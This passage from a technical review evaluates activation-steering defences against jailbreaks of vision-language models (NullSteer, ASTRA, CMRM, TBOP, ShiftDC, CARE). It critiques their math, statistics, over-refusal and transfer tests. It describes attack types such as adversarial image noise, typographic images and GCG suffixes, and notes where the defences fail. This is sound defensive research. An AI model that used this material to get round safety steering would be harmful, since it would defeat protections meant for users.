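The benign sample doesn't move, and the malicious one gets the full push towards refusal. The new harmless input gets two-fifths of that push because it has a small component outside the benign direction. The new attack moves away from refusal because the correction is linear in x, so it changes sign when x does. ASTRA's formula avoids this reversal by replacing negative values with zero.

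### What the guarantee covers

Zhu and colleagues present the null-space constraint as a theoretical guarantee that steering leaves benign behaviour intact. The guarantee is exact only for activations that are weighted sums of the benign samples' activations. Scores on MM-Vet and MMBench rose as they added benign samples and levelled off at about eight. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, for example, eight samples span at most eight of the activation space's 5,120 dimensions, or 0.16%. Almost any new harmless question will produce an activation that lies partly outside their span.

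The model could keep its general ability for other reasons. NullSteer does not subtract the mean before computing H_bH_bᵀ, so a few samples may be enough to capture the large component that activations share. Projecting it out would have much the same effect as measuring from h₀ in ASTRA. The regression also uses only 96 malicious samples, so Δ responds to at most 96 directions, and harmless activations may have small components along them. Zhu and colleagues describe the loss of ability with fewer than eight benign samples as minor. Running NullSteer with P replaced by the identity matrix would show how much the null space contributes, but their ablation doesn't include this test.

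Once there are enough benign samples to span all d dimensions, the exact null space contains only the zero vector, so Δ must be zero. To steer at all, the method then has to treat small eigenvalues as zero, which slightly changes benign activations. AlphaSteer (Sheng et al.) does this with more than 14,000 benign prompts, treating the smallest 60% of the eigenvalues as zero.

They also tested how well the protection extends to a subject missing from the benign samples. When those samples included mathematics prompts, the protected subspace contained 97% of the squared length of the activations for mathematics questions. Without those prompts it still contained 92%, and the model's mathematics scores changed little. This is encouraging, but the benign set was more than a thousand times larger than the eight samples at which NullSteer's scores levelled off.

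### The term for harmful directions

NullSteer's full objective has a third term:

‖WX − R‖² + α‖WP‖² + β‖WX − V‖²

To compute V, Zhu and colleagues mask the most important image tokens in each malicious sample and subtract the resulting activation from the original one, much as ASTRA does. V therefore points towards harm. They say that the third term discourages movement along these directions, but minimising ‖WX − V‖² brings the corrections closer to V. The two fitting terms can be combined:

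‖WX − R‖² + β‖WX − V‖² = (1 + β)‖WX − (R + βV)/(1 + β)‖² + a constant

The regression target is therefore a weighted average of the refusal and harmful directions. In the three-dimensional example, if the harmful direction for the malicious sample were (0, −3, 0) and β were 1, the target would fall from (0, 5, 0) to (0, 1, 0). Replacing V with −V would give the term its intended effect.

The published solution also doesn't minimise the stated objective. Setting the derivative to zero gives

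W[(1 + β)XXᵀ + αPPᵀ] = (R + βV)Xᵀ

so the matrix to invert is (1 + β)XXᵀ + αPPᵀ. Zhu and colleagues instead print XXᵀ + (α + β)PPᵀ, which moves β from the fitting terms to the penalty. This error probably matters less than the sign of V. Dividing the correct matrix by 1 + β shows that the two solutions differ in overall size, which λ can absorb, and in the strength of the penalty, which is α/(1 + β) in one and α + β in the other.

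The ablation suggests that the code may treat V differently from the printed objective. These results are for MiniGPT-4 with no limit on the noise:

| Terms in the objective | Toxicity score | ASR, jailbreak setting | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.65 | 34.55% | 35.90 |
| Penalty and R | 3.58 | 8.36% | 36.00 |
| Penalty and V | 4.02 | 8.57% | 36.00 |
| All three | 2.89 | 7.32% | 36.25 |

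The version with only V cuts the ASR to 8.57%, which it should not do if it pushed activations towards harm. Its results are close to ASTRA's in the same test (4.48 and 9.09%), and ASTRA subtracts a vector built in a similar way. The simplest explanation is that the code subtracts V too. Another is that any large push outside the benign directions disrupts the attack.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the refusal term R contributes most to safety, but R and V do almost equally well on their own. The full method beats the version with R by about one percentage point, or one prompt in 110. The first row is also hard to interpret. Its toxicity score matches the main comparison's score for clean pictures, not the 52.12 that the undefended model gets there with unlimited noise. Its ASR of 34.55% matches neither the clean rate of 24.55% nor the noisy rate of 53.64%.

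### Results against ASTRA

Zhu and colleagues tested NullSteer with the same kinds of noisy ImageNet pictures and text prompts that Wang and colleagues had used. The table averages the results over four noise limits:

| Model and setting | No defence | ASTRA | NullSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4, toxicity score | 48.8 | 7.3 | 5.5 |
| MiniGPT-4, jailbreak ASR | 48.6% | 11.7% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2-VL, toxicity score | 52.8 | 5.9 | 4.7 |
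| Qwen2-VL, jailbreak ASR | 71.5% | 11.2% | 9.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, toxicity score | 84.8 | 34.8 | 31.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, jailbreak ASR | 54.3% | 10.4% | 8.4% |

Both defences prevent most of the successful jailbreaks on every model. They are less effective against toxicity in LLaVA-1.5, although its toxicity score still falls far below the 75.0 that the undefended model gets with clean pictures. For each noise limit, both defences used directions learned from pictures with the same limit, so these results show how they perform when the defender knows the type of attack. ASTRA and NullSteer also report tests against other attacks and against attackers who know the defence.

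NullSteer's lead over ASTRA is small, ranging from 0.45 to 2.46 percentage points across the 12 jailbreak tests. With 110 prompts and an ASR of about 10%, a single rate has a standard error of about 2.9 points, so none of these leads is convincing on its own. The abstract reports an average ASR reduction of "over 15%" on MiniGPT-4, which appears to be the relative reduction from ASTRA's 11.7% to NullSteer's 9.8%, a difference of 1.9 points. The toxicity scores on Qwen2-VL are also close, with the closest pair at 0.07 and 0.05.

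NullSteer has the better score in all 24 tests, which is stronger evidence of an advantage than any single margin. But the figures for ASTRA and the undefended models are identical to those Wang and colleagues published, so Zhu and colleagues probably copied them instead of running ASTRA again. If so, the two defences may have been tested on different noisy images.

If the two defences succeeded and failed independently, chance alone would typically move each jailbreak margin by about four points. The actual margins vary much less, which could happen if both defences fail on mostly the same prompts. Publishing the individual answers would show whether they do.

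### General ability, speed and over-refusal

The scores on ordinary questions are closer still. XSTest scores give the percentage of safe requests that the model does not refuse.

| Model and benchmark | No defence | ASTRA | NullSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4, MM-Vet | 19.40 | 20.62 | 21.05 |
| MiniGPT-4, MMBench | 35.90 | 35.82 | 36.25 |
| MiniGPT-4, XSTest | 87.60 | 87.60 | 87.80 |
| LLaVA-1.5, MM-Vet | 32.62 | 30.55 | 31.20 |
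| LLaVA-1.5, MMBench | 72.94 | 73.23 | 73.56 |
| LLaVA-1.5, XSTest | 98.00 | 98.80 | 98.80 |
| Qwen2-VL, MM-Vet | 49.13 | 48.66 | 49.02 |
| Qwen2-VL, MMBench | 78.00 | 78.69 | 78.82 |
| Qwen2-VL, XSTest | 73.60 | 74.00 | 74.50 |

Wang and colleagues used 100 questions from MM-Vet, 200 from MMBench and 250 from XSTest. On test sets of that size, NullSteer's largest leads over ASTRA on MM-Vet (0.65 points) and MMBench each amount to less than one question. The clearest loss from either defence is on MM-Vet with LLaVA-1.5, where ASTRA lowers the score by 2.07 points and NullSteer by 1.42, but even these losses are within sampling error. The results support the claim that both methods preserve most general ability, but can't show which preserves more.

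Wang and colleagues detected refusals on XSTest by string matching. This method would miss answers like the one about the lizard, which don't help the user but contain no refusal. An unchanged XSTest score therefore doesn't prove that the model still answers the questions properly.

Neither method noticeably slows any of the three models. NullSteer adds at most 0.38 milliseconds per token and ASTRA at most 0.58. The gap between them is probably measurement noise, because NullSteer multiplies by a d × d matrix, which takes more arithmetic than ASTRA's subtraction of one vector.

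*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) includes harder tests of over-refusal for AlphaSteer, which uses the same null-space constraint in text-only models. For each jailbreak prompt that had worked on a model, it generated ten harmless prompts to resemble it. Five kept the structure of the request but changed the subject, and five reused its harmful words in an innocent question. The table shows how many of these prompts the models answered, and the change in accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

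| Model | Answered, no defence | Answered, AlphaSteer | Change in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6% | 94.2% | −4.9 points |
| Mistral-7B | 99.2% | 95.8% | −10.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.1% | 73.8% | −2.5 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 98.8% | 94.8% | −10.2 points |

*PatchBench* found that AlphaSteer made Llama-3.1-8B refuse about a quarter of the harmless prompts, mostly those with the same structure as an attack. Sheng and colleagues had found that AlphaSteer added little over-refusal on XSTest, where the same model answered 91.2% of the safe questions with it and 92.4% without. The two teams used different training data and settings, so their results don't directly contradict each other. In *PatchBench*, AlphaSteer also raised the model's refusal rate on harmful prompts from 31.2% to 87.7%.

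*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) also found that AlphaSteer lost more MMLU accuracy for a given gain in safety than the paper's own method, particularly on Qwen2.5-7B. The losses in both studies are consistent with the limits of the guarantee. Canesse and colleagues took their benign samples from two sets of instructions, and MMLU's multiple-choice questions may lie partly outside the subspace spanned by those samples. A comparable test of NullSteer would use harmless images in the same formats as the attacks.

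## CMRM and TBOP: removing the shift an image causes

CARE, VLM-Guard and ASTRA look for directions linked to harmful inputs. Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation (CMRM) and Two Birds, One Projection (TBOP) are instead based on the claim that any image, even a blank one, shifts activations away from the region where the language backbone learned to refuse. If so, a defence can measure that shift with a blank image and undo it, without learning to recognise attacks.

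### The image-induced shift

Liu, Shang and colleagues released CMRM in October 2024 and published it at ACL 2025. They gave three models the same harmful questions in five forms: with the original picture, with a blank one, with a noisy one, with a caption instead of a picture, and with the question alone. When they plotted the last input token's activation at the top layer, inputs with a picture fell in one region and text-only inputs in another.

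The caption is the most informative of the five because it tells the model in words what the picture shows. On VLSafe, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe responses to 5.52% of questions with a caption and 61.53% with the picture, so most of the rise comes from the visual format rather than the information it carries. *Internal Activation Revision* (2025) also found that images move activations away from those that text produces.

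Two clusters on a plot don't prove that the shift between them causes unsafe answers, but Zhang and colleagues' experiments with blank images give more direct evidence. When they placed the image after the request, the activations at the request's tokens stayed the same, since tokens can't attend to later ones, but the refusal rate still changed. In the one model they tested this way, changing only the last input token's activation produced about half of the effect. This supports editing that token, as CMRM and TBOP do, though the edit may miss the other half of the effect.

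They also found that in the settings where a blank image made a model stricter, the image raised refusals of harmless requests by up to 34.1 percentage points. Using either method to remove the shift from such a model could make it refuse fewer harmful requests.

### How CMRM subtracts the shift

Let h(x, I) be the activation for question x with image I, h(x) the activation for the question alone, and I₀ a blank image. Liu and colleagues assume that

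h(x, I) = h*(x, I) + α[h(x, I₀) − h(x)]

Here h* is the ideal activation, which contains the picture's content without the shift, and α is a number from 0 to 1. Rearranging gives the correction:

h* = h(x, I) − α[h(x, I₀) − h(x)]

Suppose the activation is (1, 1) for the question alone and (1, 3) with a blank image added, so the shift is (0, 2). If a real picture gives (4, 3), subtracting the shift with α = 1 gives (4, 1). This keeps the horizontal change, which the blank image did not cause.

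CMRM has two versions. The sample-level version measures the shift for each new question by running the model once with a blank image and once with no image. The dataset-level version measures it in advance on example questions and takes the first principal component as a fixed vector for each layer. Both versions edit the last input token, by default at every layer.

Anyone reproducing CMRM would have to settle three details:

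- **The sign.** The final formula subtracts h(x) − h(x, I₀), which adds the shift instead of removing it. In the example, it would give (4, 5).
- **The principal component.** As with other paired differences, PCA's centring step would discard a constant shift, and the sign of the result is arbitrary. The result also has length one, so α = 1 would not mean removing the whole shift.
- **Repeated edits.** The running vector carries each edit into later layers. If the shift is 1 at one layer and 2 at the next, subtracting both removes 3 in total, although the shift was only 2.

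The code may handle all of these correctly, but some sample answers look like overcorrection. When asked how to hurt people with skis, LLaVA-1.5-7B with sample-level CMRM gave a reasoned refusal at α = 0.7, but at α = 1 it replied, "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what you mean."

### Results for CMRM

The table gives the percentage of responses that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified as unsafe. JailbreakLLMs consists of text jailbreaks, which Liu and colleagues paired with COCO photographs.

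| Model and test | No defence | Dataset-level CMRM | Sample-level CMRM | Question alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, VLSafe | 61.53 | 5.41 | 3.15 | 1.91 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, VLSafe | 31.80 | 4.95 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| ShareGPT4V, VLSafe | 57.09 | 1.91 | 1.46 | 4.13 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, JailbreakLLMs | 21.52 | 8.33 | 4.55 | 12.73 |

The fall from 61.53% to 3.15% is the paper's main result. VLSafe's pictures are harmless and not needed for the request, which is the case that best fits the paper's diagnosis, so the result doesn't show what happens when the picture contains the harmful request.

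CMRM probably pushes the model towards refusal or confusion as well as undoing the shift. Undoing the shift alone should return the unsafe rate to its level for the question without the image, but on JailbreakLLMs the rate falls well below that, from 12.73% to 4.55%. CMRM reduced ability only slightly in the same experiments. LLaVA-1.5-7B's ScienceQA score fell from 68.03 to 66.14 with the sample-level version, and its score for describing and discussing COCO pictures fell from 79.2 to 77.3. Liu and colleagues did not test over-refusal.

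A vector learned from VLSafe alone also worked on JailbreakLLMs, where it cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate to 6.06%. The choice of layers mattered more. Editing all 32 layers of that model gave an unsafe rate of 4.32% on VLSafe, compared with 16.94% when only layers 5 to 24 were edited.

### ShiftDC: removing only part of the shift

An image's effect on the activations includes what the model has learned from the picture, so removing all of it would leave the model blind. CMRM handles this by measuring the shift with a blank image. ShiftDC, which Fu and colleagues used as a baseline for CARE, instead measures the shift with the real picture and removes only the part that makes a request look harmless. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, describe three steps:

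1. Ask the model to caption the picture, and compute m = h(x, I) − h(x, caption).
2. Take s, the mean activation for harmless text minus the mean for harmful text.
3. Remove the part of m that lies along s: h′ = h(x, I) − s(sᵀm)/‖s‖².

Multiplying the last formula by sᵀ gives sᵀh′ = sᵀh(x, caption). The edited activation therefore has the same harmfulness component along s as the captioned request, while the rest of the activation still comes from the image input. If the caption leaves out a weapon or a line of written text, the edit can't restore the missing signal.

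Zou and colleagues tested the premise with linear classifiers on LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4. Classifiers trained and tested on captioned requests distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones about 90% of the time, compared with about 65% for requests with pictures. The classifiers trained on captioned requests labelled about 70% of harmful requests with pictures as safe. The average image shift also aligned much more closely with s for successful attacks (a cosine above 0.7) than for failed ones (below 0.2).

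With ShiftDC, LLaVA-1.5-7B's ASR on pictures of written words fell from 70.3% to 6.4% for illegal activity, while its MM-Vet score barely changed, from 30.5 to 30.4. Over all 13 scenarios of MM-SafetyBench, the ASR fell only from 69.3% to 39.7%. ShiftDC can restore only the refusals that the backbone would have made from text. In the four scenarios on legal, financial, health and government matters, at least 82% of the model's answers to text-only questions were judged unsafe, and the ASR with ShiftDC stayed at 95% or more.

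### A less favourable retest

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) got much worse results from both methods. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* tests sample-level CMRM and ShiftDC on LLaVA-1.5-7B, alongside the team's own method, JRS-Rem. The tests used HADES, a set of 750 harmful instructions with matching pictures, and MME, a set of yes-or-no questions about pictures, scored out of 2,800. The ASRs are for pictures that combine a scene with written words.

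| Defence | HADES ASR | MM-SafetyBench ASR | MM-Vet | ScienceQA | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 81.4% | 32.1 | 64.0 | 1754.9 |
| CMRM | 74.5% | 48.7% | 15.3 | 45.2 | 679.8 |
| ShiftDC | 72.9% | 45.7% | 30.0 | 64.1 | 1573.0 |
| JRS-Rem | 12.4% | 11.7% | 31.6 | 64.0 | 1754.9 |

CMRM's loss of 18.8 points on ScienceQA is hard to reconcile with the loss of about two points that Liu and colleagues found for the same version on the same model. The larger loss could be due to too high a value of α, which Wei and colleagues don't report, or to the sign in the printed formula.

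JRS-Rem is based on a different explanation of the shift. Wei and colleagues argue that the model still recognises a harmful request when it comes with a picture, but fails to refuse it. Many of the harmful answers they collected warned that the activity was illegal or dangerous. They therefore define the jailbreak direction as the difference between the mean activations for harmful requests that the model answered and those it refused. JRS-Rem removes the part of the image's shift along this direction, but only if the cosine between the shift and the direction exceeds 0.2. For ordinary questions the cosine is usually below 0.1, so JRS-Rem leaves most of their activations unchanged.

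Zou and colleagues found that pictures make harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart, while Wei and colleagues found almost perfect separation. Their data may explain the difference. Zou and colleagues used requests whose harmful part was only in the picture, and they also turned harmless questions into pictures of words, so format did little to distinguish the two groups. Wei and colleagues kept the harmful wording in the text and took their harmless examples from an ordinary instruction dataset, so a classifier could separate the two by wording or style alone.

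Wei and colleagues also found that a picture's content matters as well as its presence. A blank image raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's ASR on HADES by 28.13 points. Of the five pictures they compared for each request, those that matched the text more closely moved activations further along the jailbreak direction and produced more successful attacks. This helps reconcile the blank-image results on VLSafe with the finding in *MM-SafetyBench* that relevant pictures are the dangerous ones. It also suggests a limit for CMRM and TBOP, because a shift measured with a blank image captures only the general effect of adding an image.

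### How TBOP projects the shift away

Han, Seol and colleagues (2026), in *Two Birds, One Projection*, object that CMRM needs the right α, which may differ from one input to the next. TBOP uses the direction of the shift and ignores its size:

1. For each of N example questions, compute the shift dᵢ = h(xᵢ, I₀) − h(xᵢ) at the last input token in the final layer.
2. Stack the shifts as the rows of a matrix and apply SVD.
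3. Keep the first 32 right singular vectors as the columns of V.
4. For each new input, replace that token's activation h with (I − VVᵀ)h, where I is the identity matrix.

Like VLM-Guard's first step, this is a true projection. It takes one matrix calculation per input and no extra run of the model. The formula doesn't require labels marking which questions are malicious.

Han and colleagues make a stronger claim than Liu and colleagues. They argue that the shift harms both safety and ordinary ability, so removing it should improve both. To test this, they measured shifts on 1,260 safety questions, from sets such as MM-SafetyBench, and 1,260 ability questions, from sets such as MME. The main directions of the two groups had a cosine similarity of at least 0.6. Unrelated directions would have a cosine near zero, so these two clearly overlap. But at a cosine of 0.6, they are still about 53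 degrees apart, and only 36% of the squared length of one lies along the other.

They then pushed activations further along each direction. Pushing along either one made the model answer more harmful requests and do worse on ordinary questions, and did more damage than random noise of the same size. On MME, the model increasingly answered "No" regardless of the question. In the most extreme case, its rate of wrong "No" answers rose from 15% to 100%.

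This shows that the model is sensitive to these directions, but not that ordinary activations contain too much of them. A large push the other way can also break a model. With dataset-level CMRM at α = 2, LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote only that it was not sure about something. Random noise is a weak control because it spreads over thousands of dimensions, most of which may have little effect on the answer. Pushing along a main direction of ordinary variation would be a fairer comparison.

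### Safety and ability rising together

Han and colleagues tested TBOP mainly on LLaVA-1.6-7B and used Llama Guard 4 to judge safety. They ran the dataset-level version of CMRM with α = 1.

| Test | No defence | CMRM | TBOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench ASR | 38.86% | 25.02% | 5.09% |
| HADES ASR | 39.06% | 32.30% | 5.48% |
| MM-Vet | 41.91 | 41.11 | 43.98 |
| MME | 1715.13 | 1814.89 | 1870.17 |

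TBOP does better than CMRM on all four tests. The MM-SafetyBench figures cover the scenarios where attacks succeed most often. Over all 13 scenarios, the ASR falls from 29.89% to 3.91%. The HADES result is more persuasive because none of the example questions came from HADES. LLaVA-1.6-13B shows the same pattern. Its ASR on MM-SafetyBench falls from 32.89% to 2.56%, and it improves on every ability test. Han and colleagues also report gains in both safety and ability for InstructBLIP, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5.

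MM-Vet has 218 questions, so the two-point gain there could be chance. The best evidence that ability rises comes from ScienceQA, where the 7B model's score goes from 57.20 to 63.10. ScienceQA has 4,241 questions, so the standard error of that difference is about one point.

But more than half of the ScienceQA questions have no picture. Han and colleagues appear to have used the whole set, judging by their question count. If so, and if the gain came only from removing the image's effect, the score on the 2,017 questions with pictures would have to rise by about 12 points and the score on the rest should not change. They report gains in every category of question. If those categories include questions without pictures, TBOP must also do something other than remove the image's effect.

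### Which examples and directions matter

The choice of example questions has a large effect on safety:

| Source of example questions | MM-SafetyBench ASR | MME |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 38.56% | 1686.7 |
| MME only | 36.54% | 1740.1 |
| MM-SafetyBench only | 7.10% | 1776.5 |
| Both | 5.09% | 1870.2 |

TBOP seems to need malicious questions, though they don't have to be labeled as malicious. With examples from MME alone, it barely improves safety. If all inputs shared a single harmful direction, it should have appeared in either set of examples. MME's questions may be too uniform to reveal the other directions, since they all end with the same request to answer yes or no. Using harmless but more varied questions would test this.

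Varying the number of directions supports the same conclusion. Using the first 16, which account for 85% of the variation in the shifts, leaves an ASR of 12.81%. Adding the next 16 captures only four more percentage points of variation but lowers the ASR to 5.09%. Much of the safety gain therefore comes from minor directions rather than one dominant shift. Han and colleagues did not test 32 random directions, a control like the one Fu and colleagues ran for CARE.

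### An edit to the first word

TBOP edits the output of the final layer, which the model uses only to pick the next token. When the model processes later tokens, it uses the activations that entered each layer, not this output. If TBOP edits only the last input token, as Han and colleagues describe, it can directly change only the first token of the answer. The rest of the answer can change only if that first token does.

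That may be enough for these tests. On MME, the first word is the answer, so an adjustment that made "Yes" more likely could raise the score of a model that outputs "No" too often, without improving its visual perception. On harmful requests, the first word often determines whether the model refuses or gives a list of steps.

TBOP also stops the answer once the model writes a phrase such as "I'm sorry", which prevents the model from apologising and then helping anyway. Han and colleagues mention this rule only for TBOP, so the undefended model and CMRM may have run without it. Applying the rule to all three would show how much of the safety gain comes from the projection. The comparison should also test over-refusal, because a method that makes the model more likely to open with an apology could do so for harmless requests too.

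### When the projection deletes part of the picture

TBOP's theory relies on the ideal activation h* being at right angles to every direction it removes. Han and colleagues state this as a lemma that follows from the decomposition they take from CMRM. But writing Δ for the shift, the decomposition only says that h* = h − αΔ, which holds for any α. For a single direction, h* is perpendicular to Δ only if

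α = Δᵀh/‖Δ‖²

The lemma is therefore an extra assumption that fixes α for each input. This assumption is even stronger with 32 directions, because the component of h in a 32-dimensional subspace would have to be a multiple of that one question's shift.

The earlier example shows what can go wrong. The question alone gives (1, 1) and with a blank image it gives (1, 3), so the shift is vertical. Suppose the vertical component also represents how much text a picture contains. Picture A shows a blank road sign, and picture B shows the same sign with a warning on it.

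| Activation | Picture A | Picture B |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | (4, 1) | (4, 5) |
| With the shift added | (4, 3) | (4, 7) |
| CMRM, α = 1 | (4, 1) | (4, 5) |
| CMRM, α = 0.5 | (4, 2) | (4, 6) |
| TBOP | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |

CMRM recovers both ideal activations if α is right. If α is too small, some of the shift remains, but the activations for the two pictures are still four units apart. TBOP removes the shift whatever its size, but it also removes the only difference between the pictures. It removes too much, because even the question alone had a vertical component of 1. Adding that 1 back, much as CARE adds a benign term, would correct this but would not restore the information about the lettering.

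The good ability scores don't show whether this happens in practice. If TBOP changes only the choice of the first word, the model can still read the sign from its unedited earlier layers when it writes the rest of the answer. A direct test would ask the same question about many different pictures and measure how much of the variation between the resulting activations lies in the 32 directions. Applying the projection at a middle layer, where later layers depend on the result, would then show whether the model needs what TBOP deletes.

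## How the defences fare against attacks they were not built on

A defence that learns from examples should cope with attacks that resemble those examples. Wang and colleagues, who built ASTRA, Zhu and colleagues, who built NullSteer, and Fu and colleagues, who built CARE, all report that their methods also stop unseen attacks. But an attack can be unseen in several ways:

| What is new | Example | Defences tested |
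|---|---|---|
| The request or picture | Familiar noise on a new photograph | Most, including TBOP |
| The strength of the noise | Learning from noise capped at 16/255, then facing 64/255 | ASTRA, NullSteer |
| The algorithm that computes the noise | Learning from PGD, then facing a variant of it | ASTRA, NullSteer, CARE |
| The type of attack | Learning from noisy pictures, then facing written words | ASTRA, NullSteer, VLM-Guard, CMRM |
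| What the attacker knows | Facing noise computed with the defence switched on | ASTRA, NullSteer |

Success on one row is weak evidence of success on the rows below it. Testing many attacks is not enough to show transfer either. SafeSteer's eight attack inputs include written words and several kinds of noise, but an input tests transfer only if its attack was missing from the examples used to build the defence.

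There is some evidence that VLM-Guard and CMRM transfer to a new type of attack, because directions learned without any text jailbreaks also worked against text jailbreaks. The tests of ASTRA, NullSteer and CARE cover more of the scale.

### Noise of a different strength

The main comparisons assume that the defender knows the attack's noise limit in advance, which a real defender would not. ASTRA and NullSteer therefore also tested directions learned at a limit different from the attack's, using photographs from the same ImageNet classes so that little else changed.

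NullSteer showed no obvious loss of protection against stronger noise than it was built on. Zhu and colleagues learned its directions from noise of 16/255 and report a toxicity score of 7.3 and an ASR of 9.0% against noise of 64/255. The three models in the main comparison, where the directions came from 64/255 noise, had higher ASRs of 11.48% to 15.82%. The difference could be chance, but weak noise seems to be enough to find a useful direction.

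In the reverse direction, Wang and colleagues found that ASTRA's vectors built from noise of unlimited strength worked less well against limited noise. Unlimited noise can change a picture drastically, so the resulting vector may contain much that is irrelevant to weaker attacks.

### CARE against two more noise algorithms

Fu and colleagues tested CARE against two relatives of PGD. Auto-PGD adjusts its own step size as it searches for noise. MI-FGSM adds momentum, so each step partly continues in the direction of earlier ones. These are the ASRs for Qwen2.5-VL in the jailbreak setting:

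| Algorithm and noise limit | No defence | ASTRA | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, 16/255 | 60.63 | 17.54 | 11.17 |
| Auto-PGD, 32/255 | 64.45 | 13.35 | 8.82 |
| Auto-PGD, 64/255 | 73.32 | 12.26 | 6.13 |
| Auto-PGD, no limit | 69.37 | 9.47 | 3.31 |
| MI-FGSM, 16/255 | 76.66 | 21.25 | 14.94 |
| MI-FGSM, 32/255 | 80.87 | 20.20 | 14.33 |
| MI-FGSM, 64/255 | 82.80 | 19.44 | 12.31 |
| MI-FGSM, no limit | 86.50 | 16.67 | 10.11 |

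The results for LLaVA-OneVision are similar. CARE cuts its average ASR from 68.1% to 8.4% for Auto-PGD and from 85.3% to 10.3% for MI-FGSM. Including the toxicity setting, CARE does better than ASTRA in 30 of 32 tests. Both exceptions are toxicity tests of LLaVA-OneVision with Auto-PGD.

Changing the attack algorithm makes little difference to CARE. Qwen's average ASR in the jailbreak setting is 8.2% with PGD, 7.4% with Auto-PGD and 12.9% with MI-FGSM. On LLaVA-OneVision, Auto-PGD and MI-FGSM both succeed less often against CARE than PGD, which averages 12.7%.

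These attacks are not very new to CARE, however. Its malicious examples included what Fu and colleagues call adversarial samples, and the work they cite for these computes noise for images, so CARE had probably already learned from noisy images. All three algorithms also follow the model's gradients towards a harmful answer, so their noise may affect the activations in similar ways.

The attack pictures and CARE's benign examples both came from COCO, and Fu and colleagues don't say whether any photographs were in both sets. Even with no overlap, an attack picture would differ from a benign example mainly in its noise. A noisy screenshot or drawing would be a harder test, because its underlying content would also differ from the benign examples.

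The results show that CARE works against a new noise algorithm. They don't show whether it works against a new type of attack, because its malicious set was so varied that no experiment used a type clearly missing from it.

### Whether the noise was aimed at CARE

Fu and colleagues conclude from these tests that even stronger attack procedures can't significantly compromise the model's safety. To support that conclusion, they would have to compute the noise against the model with CARE switched on. They never say they did this, and judging by the numbers, they probably didn't.

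Any picture within a limit of 16/255 is also within 64/255, so a good search aimed at the defended model should succeed at least as often when the limit is higher. In all eight series of tests (two models, two algorithms and two settings), the ASR without a defence is higher with no limit than at 16/255, but with CARE it is lower. For Qwen and Auto-PGD, the ASR with CARE falls steadily from 11.17% at the tightest limit to 3.31% with no limit.

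This pattern makes sense if the noise was computed for the undefended model. Larger noise would then push the activations further along the directions that CARE removes, which might make the attack easier to correct. The pattern could also have appeared if the noise was optimised against CARE but the search failed to find the best noise. Either way, the most impressive reductions, from 69.37% to 3.31% and from 86.50% to 10.11%, don't show how well CARE would resist an attack designed to defeat it.

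### From noisy pictures to written words

ASTRA and NullSteer had a harder test. Wang and colleagues designed it for ASTRA, and Zhu and colleagues reused it. Both defences learned only from jailbreak pictures with 16/255 noise and kept the steering strength chosen for that attack. They then faced three groups of new attacks:

- **Noise on unusual pictures.** Wang and colleagues collected 12 pictures unlike the training photographs, such as stripes, sketches and paintings. They added noise with PGD, Auto-PGD and MI-FGSM, at 16/255 and 32/255.
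- **Structure-based attacks.** They took ten requests from each of eight MM-SafetyBench scenarios, which gave 80 requests for each kind of picture.
- **A text-only attack.** They used GCG, which computes a string of text that makes the model more likely to comply.

The noise and text-only attacks used 55 requests from another benchmark, JailbreakBench. The table gives the ASR without a defence and then with NullSteer.

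| Attack | MiniGPT-4 | Qwen2-VL | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, average of six tests | 76.2 → 9.0 | 77.8 → 16.1 | 81.8 → 0.8 |
| Generated scene (SD) | 13.75 → 2.35 | 20.00 → 9.86 | 18.75 → 7.65 |
| Written words (TYPO) | 43.75 → 11.57 | 38.75 → 32.53 | 22.50 → 5.80 |
| Scene with words (SD_TYPO) | 43.25 → 6.28 | 61.25 → 38.50 | 55.00 → 24.00 |
| Text only (GCG) | 58.18 → 8.24 | 81.82 → 28.58 | 92.73 → 13.50 |

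LLaVA-1.5 gets nearly complete protection against the noise attacks, while Qwen2-VL gets much less against attacks that use writing. On Qwen2-VL, NullSteer prevents about 37% of the SD_TYPO attacks that would otherwise succeed and 16% of the TYPO attacks. The TYPO reduction is about five requests out of 80, which could be chance.

Zhu and colleagues argue that NullSteer's directions capture the meaning of harmful behaviour rather than features of one attack. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that ASTRA finds a common harmful direction that appears however an attacker triggers the behaviour. The MiniGPT-4 results fit this idea well, since every type of attack becomes much less effective. The Qwen2-VL results fit it badly, because steering should have stopped more of the attacks that use written words if those words led to harm through the same direction as noise.

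Another explanation is that the directions partly represent forced compliance. Wang and colleagues computed their noise to make the model begin its answer by agreeing to the request, and GCG usually has the same aim. Structure-based attacks aren't computed this way. This would explain why, on both Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-1.5, NullSteer prevents a larger share of the GCG attacks than of any structure-based attack, even though GCG doesn't use an image. Computing the direction from written-word attacks and testing it on noise would help distinguish the two explanations.

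The near-zero rates on LLaVA-1.5 also need some caution. NullSteer did worse on that model in the main comparison, with an average ASR of 8.4%, even though the photographs and noise there were more familiar. The two tests used different requests, and the models may refuse the 55 from JailbreakBench more readily once steering weakens the noise. Neither team reports how often the undefended models answered those 55 requests when shown a clean picture, which would show how much of the ASR came from the noise.

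NullSteer's advantage over ASTRA is again small. Its ASR is lower in most of the 30 comparisons, but always by less than two requests, and ASTRA does slightly better against written words on MiniGPT-4. NullSteer's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 80 or 55, so Zhu and colleagues may have averaged several runs or used different test sets.

### An attacker who knows the defence

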